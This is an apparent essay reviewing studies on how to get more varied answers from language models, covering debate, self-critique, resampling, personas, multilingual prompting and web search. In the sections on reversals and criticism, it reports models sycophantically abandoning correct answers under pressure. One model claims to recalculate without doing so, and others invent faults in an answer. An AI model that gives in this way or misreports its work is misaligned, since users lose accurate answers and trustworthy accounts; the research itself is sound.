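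Debate also seems to make creative answers more alike. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared debate with voting in two sets of tests, using mixed teams of models. Debate scored higher on quality (85.6 against 79.2 in one set, 84.1 against 78.8 in the other), but its answers varied less in meaning from one session to the next (3.29 against 3.41, and 2.63 against 2.89). Debate may improve each answer by steering every session towards the same kind of good answer.

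The researchers then used a modified debate that gave each agent its own "cognitive lens", a role that affects how it approaches the task. Variety rose to 3.91 and 3.08, higher than with voting, and quality stayed at about 84. Different roles can therefore keep a debate varied, although the modified debate also included other changes.

A few roles may be enough. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) had a small reasoning model consider a question from the standpoint of one role after another, choosing roles that were likely to disagree. The number of distinct opinions rose with each role but levelled off at about three roles. However, the questions were multiple choice, so the researchers were counting distinct answers, and the number of options limited that count. A fourth role might still have added a new reason for an answer already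 given.

### Does mixing models help?

On questions with right answers, replacing copies of one model with models from different companies to make their reasoning less alike has helped less than one might expect. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that mixed teams occasionally beat the best team of identical models, but usually did not.

In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of ten small models held three rounds of debate. A team of five Qwen and five Llama models solved 33.7% of a set of hard arithmetic problems, while a team of ten Qwen models solved 58.8%. Some of the difference may have come from replacing half the team with a weaker model. But agents in the mixed teams conformed to one another about as often as those in the uniform teams, so having different models did not make them more independent.

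Different models also make the same mistakes. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models, which gave the same wrong answers far more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greatest among the more accurate models. Agreement among several models about a car ban is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent opinions.

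Mixing models looks more useful when they work separately. Pooling essays raised coverage in Kim and colleagues' study, where the models had no access to one another's work and so could not change their answers to agree. Someone who wants a wide range of considerations may do better to collect the opposing cases from separate sessions before asking any model to compare them.

### A model as the dissenter in a human group

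Even if a model's objections add little new, they might lead people to raise more considerations themselves. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested a model as devil's advocate with 96 Koreans in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The participants' instructions led seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior a bold one, for example when choosing whom to promote to team leader.

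Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o read the discussion and raised a gentle counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other half, the junior could also send objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

The table gives the juniors' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7:

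| | No AI | Model's own counterarguments | Junior's objections posted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |

When the model gave its own counterarguments, juniors had a better experience and felt less marginalised, but they felt no safer speaking up. One said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. The groups' decisions changed little. Over the whole experiment, groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Juniors' ratings of how well the group considered diverse opinions rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only about 12 juniors used each version of the system, so small effects would have been hard to detect.

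The private channel made things worse. Juniors wrote more, but then watched the seniors dismiss their objections. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. In Nemeth's experiments, arguments had less effect when listeners thought the speaker was playing a role. Here, the seniors seem to have discounted sincere objections because they appeared to come from a machine.

Decisions did change in a larger experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 138 groups of three strangers tried to pick the best of three job candidates. It was another hidden-profile task, so they could identify the best candidate only by sharing what each of them knew. GPT-5 followed the chat in two thirds of the groups, without access to the facts about the candidates or the right answer. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet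 members to contribute and, when members agreed too quickly, argued for another candidate.

Without the model, 32.6% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 56.5% with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members also shared more facts that only they knew about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without the model.

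The experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the same groups also received summaries and encouragement. Greater agreement may also explain some of the improvement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the same candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous.

The people supplied the additional facts about the candidates, since the model had none. A council discussing a car ban could use a model in the same way. Even if the model has no information about local bus times, its objection could prompt the one person who knows that the last bus leaves before the clinic closes to say so.

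## Does asking a model to criticise its own answer lead it to a different one?

A model usually criticises its own answer in the conversation that produced it, whereas an opposing case can be written in a separate session. The model therefore writes its critique with the first answer in its context. If that answer was about cleaner air, further sentences about air become more likely, much as early ideas in a brainstorming session narrow the later ones. Resampling avoids this because the model generates each new answer without the earlier one in its context.

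Keeping the first answer in the conversation could also help the model give a different one. A model that has just compared time to a river can avoid that comparison in its next attempt, but in a new session it will probably make the same comparison again.

### How firmly a model sticks to its own answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's first answer affects its final one. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, which of two figures was the latitude of a city, then gave it a chance to change its answer. In half the conditions its first answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. The second prompt also described advice from another model with a stated accuracy. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree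 or give no answer.

Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible to it and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible answer. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones.

When the researchers replaced the model's correct answers on a very easy task with wrong ones, it changed 74.5% of them, so it was not just copying what it saw. Its tendency to keep the visible answer also disappeared when they told it that the answer came from a different model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related bias in six open models, which gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Someone who wants a tougher critique could therefore paste the answer into a new chat as another person's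 work, although neither study tested whether this produces new points.

Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

a fall of 17 percentage points. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence changed on average by 2.58 times as much as the rule requires. In this example, it would fall to about 37%, and the model would switch. Agreement moved its confidence by only 1.1 times the correct amount. A request for self-critique can therefore pull a model in two directions, because its own answer holds it in place while any hint of disagreement pushes it too far.

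Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pull towards the answer already given when much newer models made moral judgements. They asked each model 21 times whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly or acceptably. Where a model's verdicts varied, they put its less common verdict into the conversation as its own answer and asked again. The models would have given their usual verdict 79% of the time if asked afresh. They gave it about 42% of the time when the conversation contained only the less common verdict, and about 31% when it also contained a rationale. The models therefore tended to keep unusual answers too, but most conversations start with the usual one.

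### "Could you be wrong?"

The psychologist Hills (2025) argues in *Could you be wrong* that models have learned many counterarguments and pieces of contrary evidence that they mention only when prompted. Hills gave GPT-4o three tasks and asked "Could you be wrong?" after each answer.

In the first, the model had to assign the name Sara or John to each of 14 words, with no other text. It assigned Sara to "home", "children" and "wedding", and John to "salary", "office" and "career". After the follow-up, it said it had relied on traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list.

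The second was a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that other researchers had invented to test whether models admit ignorance. GPT-4o chose one of the patients described, although "I don't know or cannot answer" was an option. After the follow-up, it said that the disorder appeared to be fictional. It did the same with a disease that Hills made up, so it had probably not learned about the Glianorex in training.

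In the third, Hills asked the model to describe the too-much-choice effect, the idea that people with more options choose less often or are less satisfied. The model explained the effect and cited a well-known study in which shoppers bought more jam from a small display than from a large one. It didn't mention that a review of 50 experiments had found an average effect close to zero. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, the model brought up failed replications, publication bias and critical reviews.

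In this third case, the closest to an open question, the follow-up brought out contrary evidence that the model could already produce but had left out. A default answer on car bans might leave out the villagers' hospital appointments in the same way. Repeating the question can bring up more. When Hills did this after a moral dilemma, the model first listed familiar biases and only later mentioned omission bias, the preference for causing harm by doing nothing rather than by acting.

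Hills ran each demonstration more than ten times with consistent results, and found similar results with three other models. But Hills did not compare the request for self-criticism with a different follow-up or a new session. Any second reply gives a model a chance to add information, and the first task had forbidden it to explain itself. A follow-up such as "Tell me more about this effect" might also have led the model to mention the failed replications.

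All three original answers had known flaws, and each second reply began by agreeing that the model could be wrong. A test on sound first answers would be more informative. The second replies also criticised the original answers without clearly replacing them. GPT-4o offered to redo the list of names but did not, and it still called the too-much-choice effect real under certain conditions.

### What happens when people doubt their first answer

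Hills based the prompt on research with people, including an experiment in Herzog and Hertwig's *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009). In that experiment, 101 students estimated the dates of 40 historical events. About half the students then assumed that their first estimate was wrong, thought of reasons why, decided whether it was too early or too late, and made a second estimate. The others simply estimated again.

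Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for students who had looked for reasons, compared with 0.3 for those who had simply estimated again. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's improved accuracy by 7.1 points.

A second estimate can help even if it is worse than the first. Suppose an event happened in 1800 and the first estimate is 1820. A second estimate of 1750 is off by 50 years, but the average, 1785, is off by only 15. In general, if the first estimate is off by e years, the average is more accurate than the first estimate when the second is off by less than e years on the same side of the truth, or by less than 3e years on the other side. Students who had looked for reasons made estimates on opposite sides of the truth 13.6% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the others.

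The second estimates were not reliably better than the first, so the improvement came from keeping both. Other psychologists later questioned whether the instructions had helped, because the advantage disappeared under different measures of accuracy.

A user can't average two opinions about a car ban but can keep the reasons from both the first answer and the critique. A revised answer may drop some of the original reasons to make room for new ones. The larger gain from a second student also suggests seeking criticism from someone with different knowledge, because a model criticising itself draws on the same knowledge as before.

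### Ten rounds of self-critique

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested whether repeated self-critique helps more than a single critique, using three small models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study ran 144 sequences of arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks. In each of ten rounds, the model received its previous answer and an instruction to improve or correct it without adding new information. In half the sequences, the third round included one outside check, such as doing a calculation or verifying a fact.

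The main measure was edit distance, roughly the share of the text that changes from one version to the next. Without an outside check, it fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. Claude 3 Haiku's answers almost stopped changing, as their edit distance fell from 0.143 to 0.023, while the figure for Gemini fell only from 0.265 to 0.167. With an outside check, edit distance rose from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four.

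DeVilling concludes that models critiquing their own answers without outside information mostly rephrase them. In a manual review of a tenth of the sequences, the models kept changing words and sentence structure while embeddings showed less and less change in meaning. On arithmetic and code, where the answers could be checked, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

However, the models were following an instruction not to add new information, so the absence of new points is unsurprising, whereas Hills's question invited them. Edit distance also doesn't distinguish new reasons from new wording, and an answer that needs no further correction should stop changing. The rise after the outside check shows that new material changes the text, but a user could supply some of that material without a calculator or a search engine, for example by telling the model that the last bus leaves before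 the clinic closes.

### Repairing an answer or starting again

Neither Hills nor DeVilling compared self-critique with resampling. Verma (2026) did so for computer programs in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, each attempted 378 programming tasks. When a program failed its tests, the model had up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions. The table shows the share of tasks it eventually solved, by the model's size in parameters:

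| What the model saw before each new attempt | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task (resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

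The last condition, which Verma calls reflection, is the closest to self-critique. The smallest model's success rate was 6.1 percentage points lower with reflection than with resampling, and reflection used 5.5 times as much output. In the largest model, the success rates were statistically tied, but reflection used 2.5 times as much output.

Showing the smallest model the test results seems to help when compared with its first attempt, but it helped less than resampling. The model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt. Showing it the test results added 12.2 points, while resampling added 18.3, so the extra attempts were useful but seeing the failed program made them less so.

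Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% with resampling. Diagnosing the failure before retrying reduced these near-copies by about a third. Successful solutions to other tasks had no measurable effect when Verma added them to the prompt, so the harm came from the model's own attempt rather than the extra text.

Anchoring did less harm when first attempts were better. Across six model configurations from two families, the loss from seeing a failed program ranged from 13.8 points in a model that solved 20% of tasks on its first attempt to 1.9 points in one that solved 71%. The tendency to stay close to the earlier program was about equally strong at all three sizes of Qwen, but better models lost less because their earlier programs were better.

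This difference matters for open questions. A model's default answer on car bans may be good, and a second answer that stays close to it can be just as good. But staying close narrows the range of answers, and improving the first answer does not widen it.

However, resampling is probably less useful on open questions than on code. A new session rarely gave the same program again, but it usually gives the same metaphor for time. Programming tasks also have tests that identify a successful attempt, while users have no such test for finding which of eight answers on car bans contains a new point. Verma's results are good evidence that self-critique keeps answers similar, but they don't show that resampling would add more new points to a debate. Testing that would require comparing the number of distinct points in an answer plus its critique with the number in two fresh answers of the same total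 length.

In an older experiment that combined the two methods, *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) had GPT-3.5 write four separate answers to each question, criticise each one and then write a final answer. On questions that required combining several facts, this lowered accuracy to 76.2%, from 80.3% with a plain prompt. The method helped on these questions mainly when most of the initial answers were wrong, which fits Verma's finding about poor first attempts. It also improved answers on a test built around common misconceptions.

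The critiques also made GPT-3.5 less likely to choose the most common of its own answers. This can be a mistake when a question has one correct answer, because the most common answer is often right, but it is the aim when the question is open. However, the answers came from separate samples, and the critiques only affected which one the model chose.

### A new reason or a retreat?

A second answer can differ from the first in ways that have little to do with a better view of the question. Suppose the default answer on car bans supports restrictions and recommends exemptions and better buses. The user asks for its weakest points, and the model might reply in any of these ways:

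| The model's reply | What has changed |
|---|---|
| "I didn't mention patients from villages without a bus." | It adds an omitted consideration but keeps its conclusion |
| "Those patients would miss appointments, so the ban should wait until a bus runs." | It changes its conclusion for a stated reason |
| "You're right, a ban is a bad idea." | It drops its conclusion without a new reason |
| "I overlooked the need for exemptions." | It invents a fault, because the answer recommended exemptions |

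The first two replies give the user something new to consider. The third gives a different verdict, but the user learns only that the model will change its answer, and the fourth is wrong.

It is easiest to detect unwarranted reversals on questions with known answers. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then followed each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The table shows how many correct answers each model abandoned and how many wrong answers it corrected:

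| | Correct at first | "Are you sure?": abandoned / corrected | "You are wrong!": abandoned / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its correct answers after a mild question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 71% of its correct answers after a flat contradiction. Gemini 3 Pro rarely changed its answers in either case. The study did not repeat the questions without a challenge, so some of the changes may be due to chance, but chance can't explain why the same model reacted so differently to the two prompts.

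*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar test of two smaller models. They switched to a wrong answer in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases where they had been right, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their errors.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that naming an answer in the objection made small open models 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more likely to adopt it. Asking "Isn't a congestion charge better?" may therefore lead a model to support one, whereas "What did you leave out?" doesn't suggest which answer the user wants.

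Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation about a moral question with and without a user's comment, to separate the comment's effect from ordinary variation. They used 240 stories and eleven models, including several from late 2026. On average, "Are you sure?" and two insults each raised the rate of changed verdicts by 2 to 3 percentage points, while a user's opposing opinion raised it by 12 to 13. The effects again differed between models. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often when the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, but only 4.7 points more often after "I don't think your answer is right."

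Such changes can happen even when a model's first answer is stable. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times, then called it wrong after the user expressed the opposite view. The effect was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's verdicts were closely divided. A reversal on those stories is therefore especially weak evidence that the model has found a better argument, although users are also likely to want a second view on such questions.

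Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems to distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to the user. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often worked through the problem again, and when it did, it reached the right answer at least 84% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in. When a user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, it switched in 98% of the replies that showed no new calculation. In one case it said it would recalculate, but showed no working and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

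Nine of the eleven models ran with little or no reasoning before they answered, so they may behave differently with reasoning switched on. GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons, changed its usual moral verdict only twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?" In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), reasoning models under repeated pressure abandoned 9.3% of the correct answers they were least confident in, and a smaller share of the others.

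A model this stable is less likely to give in to pressure, but it is also less likely to change its conclusion when a user asks it to reconsider. It could still mention new considerations while keeping the same conclusion, but these tests would not have recorded them.

### Criticism that doesn't fit the answer

Invented faults are harder to count because someone has to check each criticism against the text. Yule Guttenbeil, an Australian lawyer, describes the problem in *Hallucinated scepticism* (2026). When Guttenbeil asks models to attack a carefully argued document, they often list weaknesses that the document already addresses, and sometimes give the same point as both a strength and a weakness. When challenged, they reply that the criticism was unfounded.

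This is one person's experience with documents he wrote himself, and authors don't always see the faults in their own work. The models' admissions are also poor evidence, because a model may withdraw a valid criticism for the same reason it abandons a correct answer. Guttenbeil recommends pushing back for three to five rounds until the model engages properly with the text, but this could just as easily teach a user which criticisms the model will give up.

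Two of Guttenbeil's other suggestions are safer. One is to tell the model that finding no real weakness is an acceptable answer. The prompt "What are the weakest points in your answer?" implies that there are some, and a model trained to follow instructions will usually supply them. The other is to make the model quote the passage it is criticising. If the criticism is that its answer on car bans overlooked exemptions, the user can see from the quoted passage that the answer recommended them. Quoting doesn't work for an omission, such as the villagers without a bus, so the user has to check that the point is missing from the answer and that the villages have no bus.

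## Do other ways of asking widen the range more?

Besides using personas, opposing cases and self-critique, a user can ask for several answers at once, ask in another language, or add details that other people wouldn't think to give. Some researchers have tested these methods directly against personas, while others have compared models' answers with the results of a web search.

### Several answers, each with a probability

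*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that tells the same joke, about coffee getting mugged, in five separate sessions. The paper proposes asking instead for five jokes in one reply, along with the probability of each. The model then gives five different jokes.

They trace the repetition to the people who rate answers for preference training. People tend to like familiar, easy-to-read text, so a rater may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. To check, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model assigned to it. More typical answers got higher ratings for overall helpfulness with both base models they used.

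Zhang and colleagues then work out what such a preference would do in training. Suppose the reward for an answer y is

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y),

where u(y) is how useful the answer really is, p(y) is its probability in the base model and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Preference training raises the reward but also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a weight β. Among equally useful answers, the trained model then gives each one a probability proportional to

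p(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

This is the temperature formula with t = 1/γ, applied to whole answers instead of tokens. Suppose three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is three times β, γ is 4, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Even a mild preference can therefore make one joke dominate, although raters found it no funnier than the others.

The ratings are good evidence that the preference exists, with α estimated at 0.57 and 0.65, but weaker evidence that it is the main cause of mode collapse. Olmo 3's reasoning version, for instance, had lost most of its variety before any preference training. The teacher models it imitated may have passed on the effects of their own preference training, but imitation could also narrow a model's answers by itself.

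The remedy does not depend on why the range is narrow. A model that nearly always gives its most likely reply will give a different one if the request changes. Its most likely reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but if asked for five jokes with probabilities, it will most likely give a varied set.

### Do the probabilities matter?

*Verbalized Sampling* compares this prompt with several simpler ones on poems, stories and jokes, using models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. For each topic or opening passage, the researchers collected 30 answers per method. The score is 100 times the average embedding distance between answers:

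| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per session | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One answer, then "another" in the same conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Five answers at once | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, after thinking step by step | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

The method's reported increase in variety, 1.6 to 2.1 times, is measured against asking for one answer per session. Most of the increase comes from asking for five answers at once. Also asking for probabilities raised the variety score by a further 6% for jokes, 17% for stories and 20% for poems.

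Human ratings show a similar pattern, so the result does not rest on embeddings alone. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 with single requests, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with probabilities. For poems, where the plain list helped less, the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

Asking for probabilities also gives the user rough control over how unusual the answers are. *PRISM* (2026) notes that few existing methods can steer a model towards more diversity on demand. With Verbalized Sampling, a user can ask for five answers that each have a probability below 0.01. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, variety rose as this limit fell. The stated probabilities need not be accurate for this to work, since a low limit could act simply as an instruction to avoid the usual answers.

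Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Both the plain list and the basic version with probabilities lowered the quality of the writing, but less in larger models. Having the larger models think step by step before answering removed this loss and improved their quality scores.

Zhang and colleagues did not include personas among the rival prompts in these comparisons, but in another test they combined personas with asking for several replies. One model asked another to donate to a children's charity, and the second model played a persona matched to a real participant. The amounts donated were closer to the real participants' donations when the simulated person listed several possible replies at each turn and the software picked one. The improvement was larger in bigger models and in those that reason before answering.

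Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that asking for all the answers in one reply gave a more diverse set than asking for one or two at a time. This fits the results for chain-of-thought prompting, where planning a whole list of ideas together widened its range.

The choice of model also matters. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each question from each of 18 open models. They removed answers that repeated an earlier one, added up the quality scores of the rest, and divided by the highest total that 50 answers could reach. On questions from real users, the best single model reached 23.8% of the maximum. Choosing the best model for each question would have raised this to 33.0%. A program trained to predict the best model from the question alone reached 26.3%.

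The single model that scored highest on these questions was one of the smallest, a version of OLMo 2 with a billion parameters. It gave many distinct answers, but on average they were worse than those of a randomly chosen model. Someone who wants only a few good considerations about car bans may therefore prefer a lower-scoring model.

### Asking in several languages

A model's training text differs between Chinese and English, so the language of a question may affect the answer. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, asked each question in English, Chinese and Japanese, then translated the answers into English and pooled them. In the fuller form of the method, each version of the question also included a persona from the matching culture, such as Huimin Chen, who was born in Beijing and loves Peking duck.

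Two other conditions separate the effect of the persona from that of the language. In one, the same cultural personas answered in English. In the other, personas such as a nightclub security guard or a Hollywood hiring manager had jobs and personality traits but no stated culture. A plain baseline used three reworded English prompts, so every method produced three answers per question.

One task used statements about social norms that between 25% and 75% of people had agreed with, such as that it is wrong to keep your health a secret. The model chose one of four ready-made answers, two that agreed and two that disagreed, each for a different reason. The table gives the entropy of the chosen reasons on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that a model always chose the same one:

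| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded English prompts | 0.079 | 0.089 | 0.050 | 0.094 |
| The same at a temperature of 1.3 | 0.161 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.236 |
| Personas with jobs and traits, in English | 0.166 | 0.128 | 0.135 | 0.143 |
| Cultural personas, in English | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.280 | 0.164 |
| Cultural personas, each in its own language | 0.300 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.471 |

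Wang and colleagues conclude that multilingual prompting beats personas, and it did in all four models. But in the two larger models, about 85% of its lead over personas with jobs came from the cultural personas, which work without translation. Language mattered far more in the two smaller models. Users of a large model may find it more useful to know that a persona's culture affects answers to moral questions more than its job does.

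The second task was to name people in various professions, such as inspiring writers. Wang and colleagues scored how varied the people were in nationality, ethnicity and region. GPT-4o scored 0.315 with reworded prompts, 0.335 with personas that had jobs, and 0.387 with the full multilingual method. Simply asking it to be as diverse as possible scored 0.370, higher than the job personas, apparently because a job such as security guard or hiring manager gives the model little reason to name writers from different countries.

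Asking in the relevant language also led to fewer invented people. The researchers took 105 Chinese names from each method's answers and had people look them up. When the prompt had a cultural persona, 97 of the names from questions in Chinese belonged to someone in the right profession, compared with 85 from questions in English. When the prompt said only that the model was a Chinese-speaking assistant, the figures were 92 for Chinese and 77 for English. Some of the variety that a cultural persona adds in English therefore comes from incorrect names.

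The models chose from ready-made reasons, so the moral task can't show whether asking in another language brings up new ones. It also measures how much the answers differ, not whether they match the views of Chinese or Japanese people. On that question, Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Louis Kwok and others, which found that asking in a culture's own language didn't help a model give representative answers, and that cultural details in English worked best. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that sampling in a mixture of languages covers more cultural knowledge and a wider range of values.

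### "You are a native speaker of Korean"

Translating every question and answer takes effort, so users may instead tell the model in English to answer as a native speaker of another language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this gives the same advice as asking in that language. They gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum. For each of 12 languages, the model either answered a translated question in that language or answered the English question as a native speaker.

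One person asked about a boyfriend who responds to every complaint by saying he didn't mean to. When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him the feedback was meant to improve the relationship and wasn't an attack. When it answered in English in the persona of a native Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility and stop defending himself.

Across all the questions, the persona answers contained more words about belonging and more positive language. Their advice was less concrete, less attentive to the other person's feelings, and less helpful for planning what to do and thinking through the consequences.

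In a separate test, each model had to choose one of three kinds of action. The table gives the share of choices:

| | English, no persona | Native-speaker persona, in English | Asked in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the person or go to an authority | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Withdraw or reduce contact | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Try a less direct route, such as mediation | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |

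The persona reduced the share of confrontations by 1.8 percentage points, about a third of the 5.3-point fall from asking in the other language. One might expect a smaller shift from a prompt that changes the voice more than the judgement. Both shifts are small, but they are averages, so a model could have changed its choice on many questions in opposite directions.

The differences do not seem to come from the wording of the persona prompt or from the translation. They kept their direction with two other versions of the prompt, and the main ones persisted when Won and Hu used only the questions whose meaning translation had best preserved. With a second judge model, 12 of the 13 differences in style and guidance also kept their direction.

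None of this shows which method's answers are closer to what Koreans would say, because Won and Hu did not ask any Koreans and the dilemmas came from an English-language forum. Someone who wants different advice can use both methods, but neither answer is evidence of Korean opinion.

### Avoiding the obvious answer

An even simpler prompt tells a model not to give the obvious answer. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports Cody Collier's test of this with everyday questions, which collected 127,918 answers from 65 models made by 30 companies. Asked for a book that will change your life, the models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. Asked what to study, they chose computer science 90% of the time. When they named somewhere to put $10,000, it was an index fund 98% of the time.

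When told to avoid the obvious answer, the models gave the same second answer. One user's reply would then differ from the default but not from the replies of other users who asked the same way. In the car-ban example, if everyone asks for an unusual objection, they may all get the one about delivery vans.

Giving the model specific details of the user's situation did change the answers, and so did giving it a random number to choose with. Unlike a one-line persona such as "retired nurse", a detail such as a last bus that leaves before the clinic closes gives the model something to reason from that most other users wouldn't supply.

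This is one person's study, although Neely says an independent recount of the data found the same pattern with slightly different figures. The models also had no memory of the user, whereas a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might already have some of the details that changed the answers. Agreement isn't always a fault, since an index fund may be good advice for most people who ask.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, a small experiment from November 2026, shows how copies of a model can converge on a new answer when asked to differ. Forty new instances of a Claude model each had to name a number from 1 to 100, and all of them said 37. When told to choose a number that few of the others would, most looked for a source of randomness and calculated a number from a session identifier they found in their environment. But they had all received the same identifier, and 18 of them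 arrived at 60. When told that the identifier was shared, many converged again, on 58 and 86.

The instances spread out about as well as dice rolls would when each had its own source of randomness, such as a private token or a shuffled list. Some prompting methods use the same principle. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one, String Seed of Thought, which adds random strings to the process for variety.

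A random number helps a model choose among the answers it can already produce, but it doesn't add new ones. If a model lists ten objections to a car ban, using a random number to pick one can stop it from always giving the first, but it will raise missed appointments only if they are on the list. The number has to come from outside the model, because a model asked for a random number may favor certain ones, such as 37.

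### Leaving the model and searching the web

A web search returns pages by many different writers, so it may offer a wider range than any prompt. In a study described in the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), Dustin Wright and others compared 27 models with Google. They covered 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, marriage, the Falklands War and K-pop. For each topic they used 200 prompts based on real users' questions, and they collected about 70 million separate claims from the answers.

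Every model gave less varied information than Google. OpenAI's GPT-5 came closest, but its information was at least 18.7% less varied. The models had the advantage of being asked about each topic in 200 ways, which one person rarely does. But GPT-5 is no longer among the best models, and the measure of variety counts different claims whether they are true or false.

Variety in the kinds of reasons is closer to what someone asking about a car ban wants. In *Comparing the Subjective Opinions and Justifications of LLMs and Web Search Engines*, Chowdhury, Hristidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 opinion questions to two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They also collected up to 100 results per question from both Google and Bing. Another model labelled each page or answer as supportive, opposed or neutral, and extracted one justification from it.

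They sorted the justifications into three types. In a debate about car bans, an epistemic justification might be evidence that traffic fumes cause asthma, a practical one that patients would miss their appointments, and a moral one that villagers should have a vote on a rule that affects them. Web pages contained a mixture of all three, whereas the models' justifications were overwhelmingly epistemic. The web pages also contained more appeals to emotion and expert authority.

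The two models agreed closely on which questions to support, with a correlation of about 0.75 between their average positions. Their correlations with the search engines were only 0.34 to 0.47. The two search engines correlated with each other at 0.81 and 0.85 on the two sets of questions, probably because they return many of the same pages.

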